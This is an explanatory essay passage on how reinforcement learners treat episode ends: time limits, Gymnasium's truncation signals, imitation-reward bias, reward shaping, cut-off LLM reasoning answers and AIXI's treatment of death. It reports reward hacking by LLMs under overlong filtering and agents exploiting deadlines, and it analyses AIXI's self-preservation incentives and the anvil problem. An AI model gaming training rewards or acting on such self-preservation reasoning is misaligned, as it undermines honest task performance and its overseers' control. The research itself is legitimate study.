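The error can also change what the robot does. Suppose the robot can take an exit that gives a reward of 7 once and ends the task. Staying is worth 10, so the robot should ignore the exit. But if one update in ten wrongly counts as an end, staying for one step and then leaving appears to be worth only 1 + 0.81 × 7 = 6.67, so the robot leaves at once. It then rarely reaches the time limit, so new experience pushes the estimate for staying back up toward 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, and staying looks better again. The estimates keep changing with the robot's behaviour, although the environment stays the same.

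### Time limits inside and outside the task

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that how an agent should treat a time limit depends on why the limit exists. If the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, rewards after that don't count, and the agent should be able to see how much time is left. If the limit is only there to give the agent varied experience during training, the agent should bootstrap from the last state as though the episode had continued. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

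One of their examples has a safe state with no rewards and a trap. Jumping into the trap gives a reward of 1, but every step inside it gives a reward of -1, so the best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that cannot observe how much time is left cannot learn this plan, and the best it can do is stay in the safe state.

In a small grid world, the agent received 50 at one goal and 20 at another, lost 1 per move and had three steps per episode. A standard learner without a clock correctly valued the square next to the better goal at 49. For squares further away, it mixed cases where time remained with cases where time had run out. Pardo and colleagues' formula gives these squares values of about 31 at two moves from the goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. The last value should be zero, because no agent can make four moves in three steps. The learner set off for goals it couldn't reach,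 losing 1 on every move. With a clock, the agent stayed put when too little time remained. With partial-episode bootstrapping, it always headed for the better goal, which is the right policy when the task has no real time limit.

The time left also affects how much risk is worth taking. Another task put a car behind a slow queue, with an exit nine places ahead. Waiting moved the car forward 50% of the time. Overtaking succeeded 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it caused a crash that ended the episode. The only reward was for reaching the exit. An agent with access to a clock learned to adapt its overtaking to the time and distance left, whereas agents without one learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each place in the queue.

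Pardo and colleagues also tested a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), on 19 simulated control tasks. Adding the remaining time to its observations improved its results on several tasks. The improvement was clearest without discounting, where the ordinary version often became unstable. On a 300-step task, a one-legged robot called Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, when falling would no longer lose it any future reward.

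A robot that is supposed to keep hopping should not learn this. With partial-episode bootstrapping, Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, which had no terminal state, the agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

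The last experiment used experience replay, in which a learner stores old steps and trains on them again. The standard learner did worse as its store grew. Pardo and colleagues explain that the pattern of time-outs depends on how the agent behaves, so old records no longer match the policy once it changes. When the learner bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

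These results suggest that missing percepts do not automatically count as zero reward. A learner receives nothing more from an episode after a time limit cuts it short, just as it receives nothing after a true end, but it can still assign a positive value to the time after the cutoff, provided the designer tells the algorithm that the end was artificial.

### Two signals instead of one

The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a standard software interface between learning algorithms and their environments. Its predecessor, Gym, reported every ending through a signal named "done" and put the information about time limits in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled time limits correctly (DQN, or deep Q-network, is a common bootstrapping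 algorithm).

From version 0.26 of Gym onwards, and in all versions of Gymnasium, the interface returns two signals. "Terminated" means that the agent reached an end that belongs to the task, and "truncated" means that something outside the task stopped the episode. The correct target is

target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × (estimated value of the next state),

where "terminated" is 1 for a true end and 0 otherwise. The developers could have hidden the extra information inside the old signal. They decided against it because old programs would have kept running without errors and nobody would have had to correct them. The change doesn't prevent the mistake, though. A user's report on GitHub points to a DQN agent whose code merges the signals again in the line "done = terminated or truncated".

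The labels depend on how the designer describes the task. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats a robot falling down as termination and a robot going out of bounds as truncation. Both robots might be switched off at that moment, but the learning algorithm estimates future reward for the one that went out of bounds and assigns zero to the one that fell. A deadline that is part of the task counts as termination, and the agent should then be able to observe the time left.

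### When the agent learns its rewards from an expert

Some agents start without a reward function and must learn one from demonstrations. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a program called a discriminator estimates the probability D that each step came from the expert rather than the agent. The higher D is, the more reward the agent earns for that step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the formula for turning D into a reward can matter more than the demonstrations, because the time after an episode still counts as zero reward.

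One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it favours long episodes. Another, log D, is never positive, so it favours short episodes.

In an example from the paper, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. An imitator could go back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first step before finishing. The discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from state 1 to state 2 and D = 2/3 for the step to the goal. Under the always-positive formula, with logarithms to base 10, the rewards for these steps are about 0.30 and 0.48. The backward step earns roughly zero because the expert never takes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so the agent earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

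The same bias can make a poor imitation method look good. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that output D = 0.5 at every step. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent that learned to copy the expert's actions directly. A constant positive reward is enough to teach the agent to stay upright, which it must do to score well on Hopper.

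A reward formula that can be positive or negative doesn't solve the problem. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, uses log D − log(1 − D), which is negative when D is below 1/2. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to end their episodes early.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by using the discriminator to set the reward after an episode ends. They added an absorbing state to every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's, and marked it so that the discriminator could identify it. In the three-state example, a discriminator that cannot distinguish the expert's absorbing state from the agent's outputs D = 1/2 there, which gives a reward of 0.30 per step. The expert's route reaches the absorbing state two steps sooner and so gains about 0.59.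 If the other rewards stay the same, this outweighs the detour's advantage of 0.29.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied the demonstrations. The agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, when it used the always-positive formula and received zero reward after the episode ended. It quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations when the reward for the absorbing state was learned instead.

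Martin and colleagues had restored the agent's preference between living and dying by shifting the reward for death along with all the others. In this method, the learner uses the expert's behaviour to find a suitable reward for the time after the end, so no designer needs to know how far the other rewards have shifted. The method still needs correct labels for which episodes reached a terminal state, because it adds the absorbing state only to those.

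### Extra rewards and the last state

Designers often add rewards to guide a slow learner, such as a bonus for approaching a goal. A badly chosen bonus can keep the agent near the goal forever, as happened on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a safer kind of bonus. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

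γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each move. They proved that this preserves the best policy, and that no other added reward does so in every task without further assumptions.

The proof leaves a trap at the end of an episode. When we add up the discounted bonuses over N steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out. What remains is

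γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The agent's actions can affect which state an episode ends in, but not which state it starts in. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential zero, the shaped returns are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

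Setting the potential of the last state to zero solves the problem. Both leftover terms then disappear, and the goals are again worth 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the bonus for the final move, but this only shifts the problem back one step, to the potential of the second-to-last state. Ng and colleagues had ruled out bonuses for actions taken in a goal state, but that isn't enough either, because the goal's potential is also part of the bonus for the move into the goal.

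Grześ applies the rule to any state where an episode stops, including one where time runs out. That is correct if the learner counts no reward after that point. If the learner instead bootstraps from that state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, the designer should keep the ordinary potential. The bonuses have already lowered the learner's estimate of that state's value by Φ, which cancels the leftover term.

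The rule also applies when a designer adds a constant to every reward. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 2 from each reward is the same as giving every nonterminal state a potential of 20, since the bonus for an ordinary move is then 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. The final move enters a state with potential zero, so its bonus must be −20. If the designer subtracts only 2 there, the final reward is 18 too high, which makes stopping look better than it is.

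### Answers cut off at the length limit

The same problem now arises on a large scale in training language models. Developers train them to reason by having them solve mathematics or programming problems and checking the answers with a program. Each token, a word or part of a word, is an action, and the episode should end when the model finishes its answer. Since long answers take a lot of computation, developers also set a maximum number of tokens. An answer that reaches the limit usually has no final result to check, so the program scores it as wrong.

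Many of these systems can't bootstrap at the cut because they don't estimate values. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average, so the effect of a zero depends on the other scores. If 8 of 16 answers are right and score 1, an unfinished answer that scores 0 is half a point below average, and training makes it less likely. If all 16 are unfinished and score 0, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024, about 3% were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

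In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noted that sound reasoning could receive the full penalty merely for being long, because their rewards were 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an unfinished answer. They first left all unfinished answers out of the training update, a technique they call overlong filtering. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, from 30 to 36.

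Yu and colleagues later added a gradual penalty. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lost nothing, and beyond that the penalty rose steadily to 1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens received 0.5 instead of 1. This step raised the score from 38 to 41, and the complete system reached 50. They added their techniques one after another, so the gains of six and three points might differ in another order or for another model.

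Two months later, *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gave a less favourable account of filtering. Its experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off about 40% of answers at first. Overall accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of the finished answers. When unfinished answers counted as wrong, the model first improved mainly by finishing more often, while the accuracy of its finished answers fell sharply.

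Leaving unfinished answers out altogether had the opposite effect. Finished answers became more accurate, but more and more answers hit the limit and overall accuracy fell, which the report calls "a form of reward hacking". For example, a model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right solves 30% of the problems. A model that finishes 40% and gets 60% of those right solves only 24%, but it looks better if unfinished answers are ignored.

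When the researchers then tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, enough to avoid most cuts, filtering did not improve accuracy. Training that penalized unfinished answers had shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy, and the model could still learn to write longer answers when the limit was later raised. The penalty did add the noise that Yu and colleagues wanted to remove, but it also taught the model to finish within the limit. The researchers therefore trained the Skywork models without filtering.

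*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) suggests one reason for the mixed results. In experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, filtering helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens and very little at 20,000. The shorter limit cut off many answers partway through sensible reasoning. At the longer limit, most unfinished answers were repetitive or showed no sign of ending, so leaving them out lost little. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, filtering also reduced the share of unfinished answers that were stuck in repetition, a more encouraging result than Skywork's rising number of cut-off answers. The paper also reports that weaker models sometimes gave the right answer and then rambled until the limit, and the checker still scored these answers as correct.

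Some developers cut answers off at a token limit to train models to write shorter ones. If users will face the same limit, it is part of the task, and scoring an unfinished answer as a failure is reasonable. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that training with a limit of 8,192 tokens lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, but by 4.1 points on AIME, where more than 75% of the answers had been longer than that. A limit of 4,096 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME by 9.7 points. A short limit can still be useful as a first stage. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training in which the limit rose in steps from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. The first stage brought no improvement by itself, but skipping it led to worse results later, perhaps because the model had not learned to write more compactly.

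A system can also complete the unfinished answer. The method in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) stops the reasoning, then adds a short closing sentence and a final answer so the checker has something to score. The paper argues that this barely disturbs training because the added text is short compared with the reasoning.

Cut-off answers are still a problem in 2026. *PAEC* (2026) describes training with a limit of 3,072 tokens, which initially cut off about a tenth of the answers. The share fell as the model adapted to the limit. The paper acknowledges that the limit may select against long answers even when their reasoning is useful, and leaves tests with longer limits to future work.

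## Does probability missing from the agent's forecast mean death or ignorance?

Programmers who train agents can label each ending as a termination or a truncation, but nobody supplies these labels to AIXI. If its forecast gives the possible next percepts a total probability of 0.8, the missing 0.2 could be the chance that the stream is about to end, or it could be probability that AIXI's hypotheses failed to assign to anything. In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, an agent that treats the missing probability as death takes the safe action, while a cautious agent that treats it as ignorance takes the risky one.

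### One program, two readings

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that flips coins as it runs and writes symbols on a tape it can never erase. The machine may halt or loop forever without writing another symbol. AIXI's mixture includes programs like this. Suppose one of them reproduces the cleaning robot's first ten percepts and then loops.

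On the death reading, this program describes a world in which the robot receives only ten percepts. Martin and colleagues interpret AIXI's hypotheses this way, and the real environment may also stop producing percepts. Meulemans and colleagues distinguish two versions of this reading. If an environment's probabilities sum to less than 1, the world may end, and the agent with it. If a policy's probabilities for the next action sum to less than 1, the agent may fail to act, and they assume that it then ceases to exist.

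Wyeth and Hutter propose a second reading, in which the program is a predictor that worked for ten steps and makes no eleventh prediction. AIXI's mixture is then a practical way to combine many predictors, none of which has to be a true description of the world, and the missing probability is a defect in the predictors. Wyeth and Hutter think the mixture would predict better if it redistributed this probability, but they know of no standard way to do so.

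If missing probability means death, the designer has to decide what value the agent gives to percept streams that end. If it means ignorance, the agent needs a way to choose between actions when its probabilities are incomplete.

### A set of forecasts instead of one

The cleaning robot's forecast gives "floor clean" a probability of 0.5 and "floor dirty" a probability of 0.3. On the ignorance reading, another percept will arrive, but we don't know how to divide the missing 0.2 between the two possibilities. The true probability of "floor clean" could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and the rest is the probability of "floor dirty".

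Such a collection is called a credal set, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines as a closed and convex set of probability distributions. The paper credits Isaac Levi and Peter Walley with much of the groundwork. A set is convex if every blend of two members is also a member, and closed if it includes its own boundary, here the forecasts that give a clean floor a probability of exactly 0.5 or exactly 0.7. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when no single distribution represents what someone knows.

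Wyeth and Hutter build the credal set for a semimeasure from its core, which contains every ordinary probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Informally, a distribution in the core can divide the probability missing after a particular history in any way among the endless streams that begin with that history.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 3 for a clean floor and 1 for a dirty one, and consider only the next step. If all the missing probability goes to the dirty floor, the expected reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If it all goes to the clean floor, the expected reward is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. The credal set allows every value from 2 to 2.4, so the agent needs a rule for picking one. Wyeth and Hutter study the most pessimistic rule, under which the agent takes the lowest value for each policy and chooses the policy whose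 lowest value is highest.

### How the Choquet integral finds the worst case

They calculate the lowest value with the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a quantity f that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 upward,

where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure gives to f being at least b. With ordinary probabilities, this is just another way to calculate an average. Instead of multiplying each reward by its probability, we build the total up in layers and multiply the thickness of each layer by the probability of reaching it.

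The robot's reward will be at least 1 whatever happens, so the layer from 0 to 1 contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The layer from 1 to 3 is two units thick, and the robot reaches it only if the floor is clean, so it contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. The total is 2, the lowest value in the credal set.

The result is pessimistic because missing probability counts toward an event only if the event holds no matter how the stream continues. Either percept gives a reward of at least 1, so the first layer includes the missing 0.2, but only one gives a reward of 3, so the second layer leaves it out. The missing probability is therefore multiplied by the lowest reward that any continuation gives. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1995 that, for bounded quantities and a class of semimeasures that includes these, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value over the core.

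If the missing 0.2 meant death with zero reward, the robot's expected reward would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8. This is lower than its expected reward under any distribution in the credal set, because zero is less than either reward the robot could receive.

### When pessimism and death have the same value

If a dirty floor gives a reward of 0 instead of 1, the death reading gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The pessimistic reading gives the same value, because it assigns the missing 0.2 to the worst percept, which has a reward of 0.

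Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 11 extends this to whole streams. If the set of possible rewards is finite, contains 0 and has no negative members, the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the standard value of the policy. After any finite history, the worst possible continuation gives zero reward at every later step, so the agent's total is what it had already received, just as if the stream had stopped. Martin and colleagues had obtained the same value with an absorbing death-state that gives zero reward, whereas the pessimistic agent obtains it without a death-state and without assuming that streams end.

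When zero is the lowest possible reward, the death and ignorance readings therefore imply the same behaviour. If an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 stays away from actions with a lot of missing probability, it might be avoiding death or assuming the worst about what it cannot predict, so its caution is not evidence for the death reading.

The readings lead to different values when zero is not the lowest possible reward. Suppose the only possible rewards are −1 and −0.5, with discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. One action is certain to give −0.5 at every step, and another leaves no probability for any further percept. If the missing probability means death, the second action is worth 0 and the agent takes it, as Martin and colleagues' theorem about negative rewards predicts. On the pessimistic reading, the second action is worth −1, because the worst continuation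 gives −1 at every step, so the agent takes the first action, which is worth −0.5.

More generally, adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the pessimistic agent's choices. Every distribution in its credal set covers only endless streams, so the constant shifts every policy's value by the same amount. So the link between the reward range and self-preservation depends on interpreting missing probability as death.

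### Approximating the value from below

Wyeth and Hutter also give a technical argument for the Choquet integral. AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate its probabilities from below. Their Theorem 16 shows that a program can also approximate values from below when they are defined by a Choquet integral. This requires the interaction's probabilities to be lower semicomputable, and the agent's utility function (its score for each complete stream) to be lower semicomputable, continuous and never negative. Continuity means that events far in the future change the score very little, which is true of discounted rewards.

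The standard value can lose this property when rewards are negative. Suppose a computer has so far found a probability of 0.5 for a percept with a reward of −1, and missing probability counts as zero reward. It then estimates the next step's expected reward as −0.5. If it later finds another 0.3 for the same percept, the estimate falls to −0.8. When all rewards are zero or negative, the estimates approach the value from above rather than from below, and with rewards of both signs they can move either way.

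The pessimistic rule avoids the problem in this example. If −1 is the lowest reward, the computer counts all the probability it has not yet found as −1 from the start, so finding out where that probability belongs can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

This advantage is limited. Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the standard value already leads to a limit-computable version of AIXI that comes within any chosen margin of the best policy. A program can keep producing better guesses at the agent's actions, but nobody can tell when the guesses have become correct. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that lower semicomputability doesn't directly improve this result. It does help to show that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, approaches the ideal agent, depending on the strength of its proof system.

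The Choquet integral also can't represent every attitude to death, because it always assigns a finite stream the value of its worst endless continuation. For example, if the possible rewards are 0 and 1, no Choquet integral of the rewards can count each step after the end as 0.5.

### Sharing out the missing probability

Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI extends, proposed a simpler treatment. Solomonoff normalisation divides each probability by the total that the forecast assigns at that step:

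ν_norm(e | history, action) = ν(e | history, action) / Σ ν(e′ | history, action)

The sum runs over all possible percepts e′. The robot's 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. With rewards of 3 and 1, the expected reward is 2.25, which lies between 2 and 2.4, the lowest and highest expected rewards the credal set allows.

Normalising a mixture roughly amounts to ignoring any hypothesis that has no prediction for the current step. For example, a hypothesis with weight 0.75 might give "floor clean" a probability of 0.2 and "floor dirty" 0.8, while another with weight 0.25 has stopped predicting. The mixture's probabilities are then 0.15 and 0.6, and dividing them by their sum, 0.75, gives back the first hypothesis's 0.2 and 0.8. On the death reading, the missing 0.25 is instead the robot's chance of dying at this step.

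The rule fails when a forecast gives every symbol zero probability, because it would require dividing by zero. In that case, Meulemans and colleagues allow any probabilities that add up to the correct total, such as an equal share for every symbol. The value of an action that is certain to end the stream then depends on this arbitrary choice.

Normalisation also has a computational price. Leike and Hutter list Solomonoff's universal mixture as lower semicomputable, but its normalised version as only limit computable.

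### Counting only the streams that never end

AIXI's older value formula, the iterative one, gives no credit for rewards in streams that stop. Leike and Hutter trace it to minimax search, the method by which a chess program looks ahead a fixed number of moves and scores the complete line of play. Hutter adapted this method to uncertain environments by averaging over what the environment might do. It causes trouble only because the probabilities in AIXI's mixture can run out before the line is complete. Meulemans and colleagues note that some references still define value this way. (The letters can confuse readers of the originals: the 2015 paper writes the older formula as V and the newer one as W, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* swaps them.)

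The older formula does not divide by the probability of surviving forever, so it does not condition on survival in the usual sense, although Leike and Hutter describe it that way. Suppose an agent is certain to receive a reward of 2 at the first step. The stream then has an even chance of ending, and otherwise it continues forever with a reward of 2 at each step. With the same discount weights as before, an endless stream is worth 2. The older formula multiplies this by the 1/2 probability that the stream never ends, which gives the policy a value of 1. True conditioning would give 2, as normalisation does. If the end is worth zero and the first reward counts, the value is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5.

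The older formula is also much harder to approximate. In a proof for agents that don't discount rewards, Leike and Hutter use an environment in which, after a certain history, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever. The other gives a reward of 1 at every step if a particular computation succeeds, but otherwise the stream eventually ends. They adapt this to discounted rewards by using an endless series of computations instead of one. Under the older formula, the second action then has a value of 1 if every computation succeeds and 0 if even one fails, so no finite number of successes can establish that its value is 1. Under the newer formula, a failure in the distant future has almost no effect on the value, because the agent keeps the rewards it received before then.

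From this they prove that, for at least one universal machine that defines AIXI's hypotheses, no limit-computable policy stays close to the best one under the older formula.

### The risky policy under all four treatments

In the perilous environment, action 2 offers a reward of 2, with an even chance that the stream ends before the reward arrives. Only this action has missing probability, so the value of always choosing it depends on how that probability is treated. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 under every treatment.

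If the end is worth zero, the risky policy has its usual value of 2/3.

The pessimistic value is higher because this environment has no zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter point out that their Theorem 11 doesn't apply here. The lowest available reward is 1, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step after the apparent end. By step t, which has a discount weight of 2^(−t), the stream has apparently ended with probability 1 − 2^(−t). This adds

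Σ 2^(−t) × (1 − 2^(−t)) × 1 = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

and brings the total to 4/3. The risky policy can't do worse than the safe one, because the safe reward is also the worst reward on the list.

If only endless streams count, we look at the streams that reach some distant step m. Their total reward is less than 2, and their probability is 2^(−m), which shrinks to zero as m grows, so the risky policy is worth 0.

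With normalisation, a reward of 2 is the only percept that can follow action 2. Its probability of 1/2 becomes (1/2)/(1/2) = 1, so the policy earns 2 at every step and is worth 2.

The same calculations work for other levels of risk:

| Treatment of missing probability | Value at a risk of 0.1% | Value at a risk of 50% | Value at a risk of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end is worth zero | 1.996 | 2/3 | 0.001 |
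| The worst available reward continues | 1.998 | 4/3 | 1.0005 |
| Only endless streams count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalisation | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last two treatments don't respond to the size of the risk. An agent that counts only endless streams refuses a risk of one in a thousand per step, even for twice the reward. If every action carried at least that much risk, all policies would be worth 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another. A normalised agent has the opposite fault and takes action 2 as readily at a risk of 99.9% as at 0.1%.

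Normalisation can even make a guaranteed end attractive. If we add a third action that always ends the stream, and the designer replaces the missing probability with equal chances of rewards of 1 and 2 at every later step, that action is worth 1.5, more than the safe policy.

The pessimistic value also depends on the list of possible rewards, though this seems irrelevant. If the lowest reward on the list is m, the risky policy is worth 2/3 + 2m/3 at a risk of one half. Adding a reward of 0 that the environment never gives would lower the value from 4/3 to 2/3, and the agent would switch to the safe action. Even the original 4/3 relies on a continuation that cannot occur, because action 2 never gives a reward of 1 in this environment. The credal set allows it because the missing probability may go to any stream that begins with the right history.

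### Doubts about both readings

Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. In his note on the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth likewise calls the death interpretation insufficiently justified. Leike and Hutter speak of an environment ending only as an informal interpretation, and they call the question of whether an environment can reasonably have a chance of ending "a philosophical debate we do not want to engage in". Martin and colleagues defend the death interpretation but warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ideal ones they analyse.

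The case for pessimism is no stronger, since Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. If we assume only ignorance, the risky policy in the perilous environment could have any value from 4/3 to 2. There is a reasonable argument for some caution, because an agent can't steer toward outcomes it can't predict, and those outcomes will probably be worse than the ones it plans for. But that argument supports a value somewhat below the planned one, not one that assumes the lowest possible reward at every step forever.

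Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and "not very deep", and *AIXI with general utility functions* adds that the conference paper lacks complete proofs. The note treats the computability result as one line of evidence that pessimism may be natural and says the implications need further study. As an alternative to pessimism, Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a form of normalisation with a better philosophical justification. Solomonoff's normalisation would be a dangerous default for an agent that can be destroyed, because the agent would give no weight to the risk that the missing probability means death.

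## Would AIXI expect the destruction of its body to end its percepts?

AIXI could expect the destruction of its body to end its percepts, but nobody has proved that it would. Until its body is destroyed, its experience can be equally consistent with its percepts ending at that point, going blank forever or continuing as usual. Its forecast therefore depends largely on which of these outcomes the shortest programs predict.

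### Why AIXI might drop the anvil

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the anvil problem as a dialogue. Rob B presents criticisms from Bensinger and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, while the fictional Xia defends AIXI.

In Rob B's argument, AIXI judges an action only by the percepts and rewards it predicts, and it assumes that its future actions will come from its own formula, applied to accurate memories. No hypothesis in the mixture can change that assumption. The robot can therefore learn that the cabinet contains a computer and that heavy weights crush cabinets, without concluding that a crushed cabinet would stop it from choosing actions.

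Xia asks what AIXI would expect to see after the anvil lands. Rob B's guesses depend on what AIXI has experienced so far. If all its percepts have come from a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If grit on the camera lens has often blurred its view, it might expect to see better without the camera. It might even expect to fly once its heavy body no longer holds it down.

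Such expectations remove a reason for caution, but they don't give AIXI a reason to act. For Rob B, that reason is the value of information. Suppose some hypotheses predict a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. An agent that expects to survive the fall also expects to lose little by jumping to find out, so a good Bayesian (an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability) would jump. The same reasoning could lead it to drop an anvil on itself.

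### What AIXI's hypotheses leave out

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the limitation behind this argument without using the anvil example. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the computable environments in its mixture can contain a machine that runs it.

Nobody can build AIXI, but its computable version, AIXItl, has the same gap. AIXItl considers only programs shorter than l bits that run for at most t steps per turn, and running all of them takes roughly t × 2ˡ steps. With l = 10 and t = 1,000, that is about a million steps per turn. A world containing this agent's computer must also carry out about a million steps per turn, a thousand times more than any of the agent's hypotheses may use. Soares concludes that such an agent "would assign zero probability to its own existence".

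Bensinger describes the same gap as a missing type of hypothesis. AIXI always identifies its percepts with the output of a program, so it can't consider other ways of linking its experience to physical events, such as the idea that seeing the number 3 is the same event as a certain pattern of bits in a modelled computer. Bensinger would replace AIXI with an agent that looks for the simplest lawful universe in which its data is likely to arise, together with rules (bridge hypotheses) that link physical events to its experience. Xia replies that nobody has shown this would work better, and Bensinger calls the worry reasonable.

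Soares uses a game called Heating Up to show when the gap matters. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can take one with action P. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires a very long calculation. A thermometer in the box measures the heat coming from the agent. If the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes and the agent receives 0 whatever it does. Otherwise, it receives 1 for P or 10 for X.

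In this game, the reward depends on how the agent reaches its decision as well as on the decision itself. AIXI's environments receive only the decision, so none of them can include the game's rules. An agent that ran through every hypothesis before each move would presumably overheat every time. It could learn that the box never gives a reward, but it couldn't represent that a shorter calculation would have won it a prize.

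The anvil is an easier case. Whether it falls depends on the robot's action, which a program receives as an input and so doesn't have to compute. The program can model the anvil and the cabinet, and stop sending percepts once the anvil hits the cabinet. AIXI can therefore have a hypothesis in which crushing the cabinet ends its percepts, even though it has no hypothesis in which the cabinet computes its choices.

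### Can AIXI represent the end at all?

Participants in this debate have often made a stronger claim. Rob B says that Hutter defined AIXItl so that it cannot conclude that it will die. Houshalter, commenting on Bensinger's dialogue, wrote that AIXI won't necessarily drop an anvil on its head but cannot believe its input will ever stop.

This is wrong about AIXI as normally defined. Some of its hypotheses predict only a finite beginning of the history. Wyeth and Hutter start from this fact, and Martin and colleagues built their theory of death on the probability that these hypotheses leave unassigned. Soares's own definitions also allow an environment to stop after a last turn. His formula for the agent's score adds up rewards only to that turn, so the time afterwards counts as zero.

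The claim does hold for an agent that normalises its forecasts at every step, because normalisation gives the end of the stream no probability. It also seems natural to anyone who comes to AIXI from Solomonoff's theory of prediction. In Soares's version of that theory, a predictor gives a probability that the next bit is 1 and assigns the remaining probability to its being 0, so it cannot forecast that no bit will come. Its score counts only the bits that arrive, so it can have an excellent score and still be useless for predicting whether its input will stop.

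Xia suggests giving AIXI a symbol for death, for example by using 0, 1 and 2 as its percepts, with 2 meaning "DEATH". Rob B answers that the label changes nothing if a program can print 2 and then go back to printing 0s and 1s. Xia therefore removes every hypothesis in which anything other than DEATH follows DEATH, and adds that halting programs would serve the same purpose. Rob B objects that AIXI would still consider death improbable, though he doesn't deny that either change would let AIXI represent it.

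Martin and colleagues used much the same device, a death-percept, two years later. Standard AIXI doesn't need Xia's changes, because its mixture already includes programs that stop producing percepts and programs that repeat the same percept forever.

In the comments, Bensinger also objected that programs that halt describe a world in which everything ends, rather than a world without AIXI. Cyan, a Bayesian statistician, replied that the hypotheses model entire universes, which can include times when the agent is absent. The disagreement makes no difference to AIXI's choices, since AIXI counts only the rewards it receives. It would matter for an agent whose goal was to fill the world with diamonds, an example Soares uses, because that agent would have to predict how many diamonds there would be after its own destruction.

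### Three forecasts for a falling weight

Suppose the cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so leaving the weight alone is worth 10. The robot also has some reason to think that tipping the weight onto the cabinet would increase its total reward by g if its percepts continued as usual.

| Forecast | What follows the impact | Value of tipping the weight |
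|---|---|---|
| The stream ends | No further percepts | 0 |
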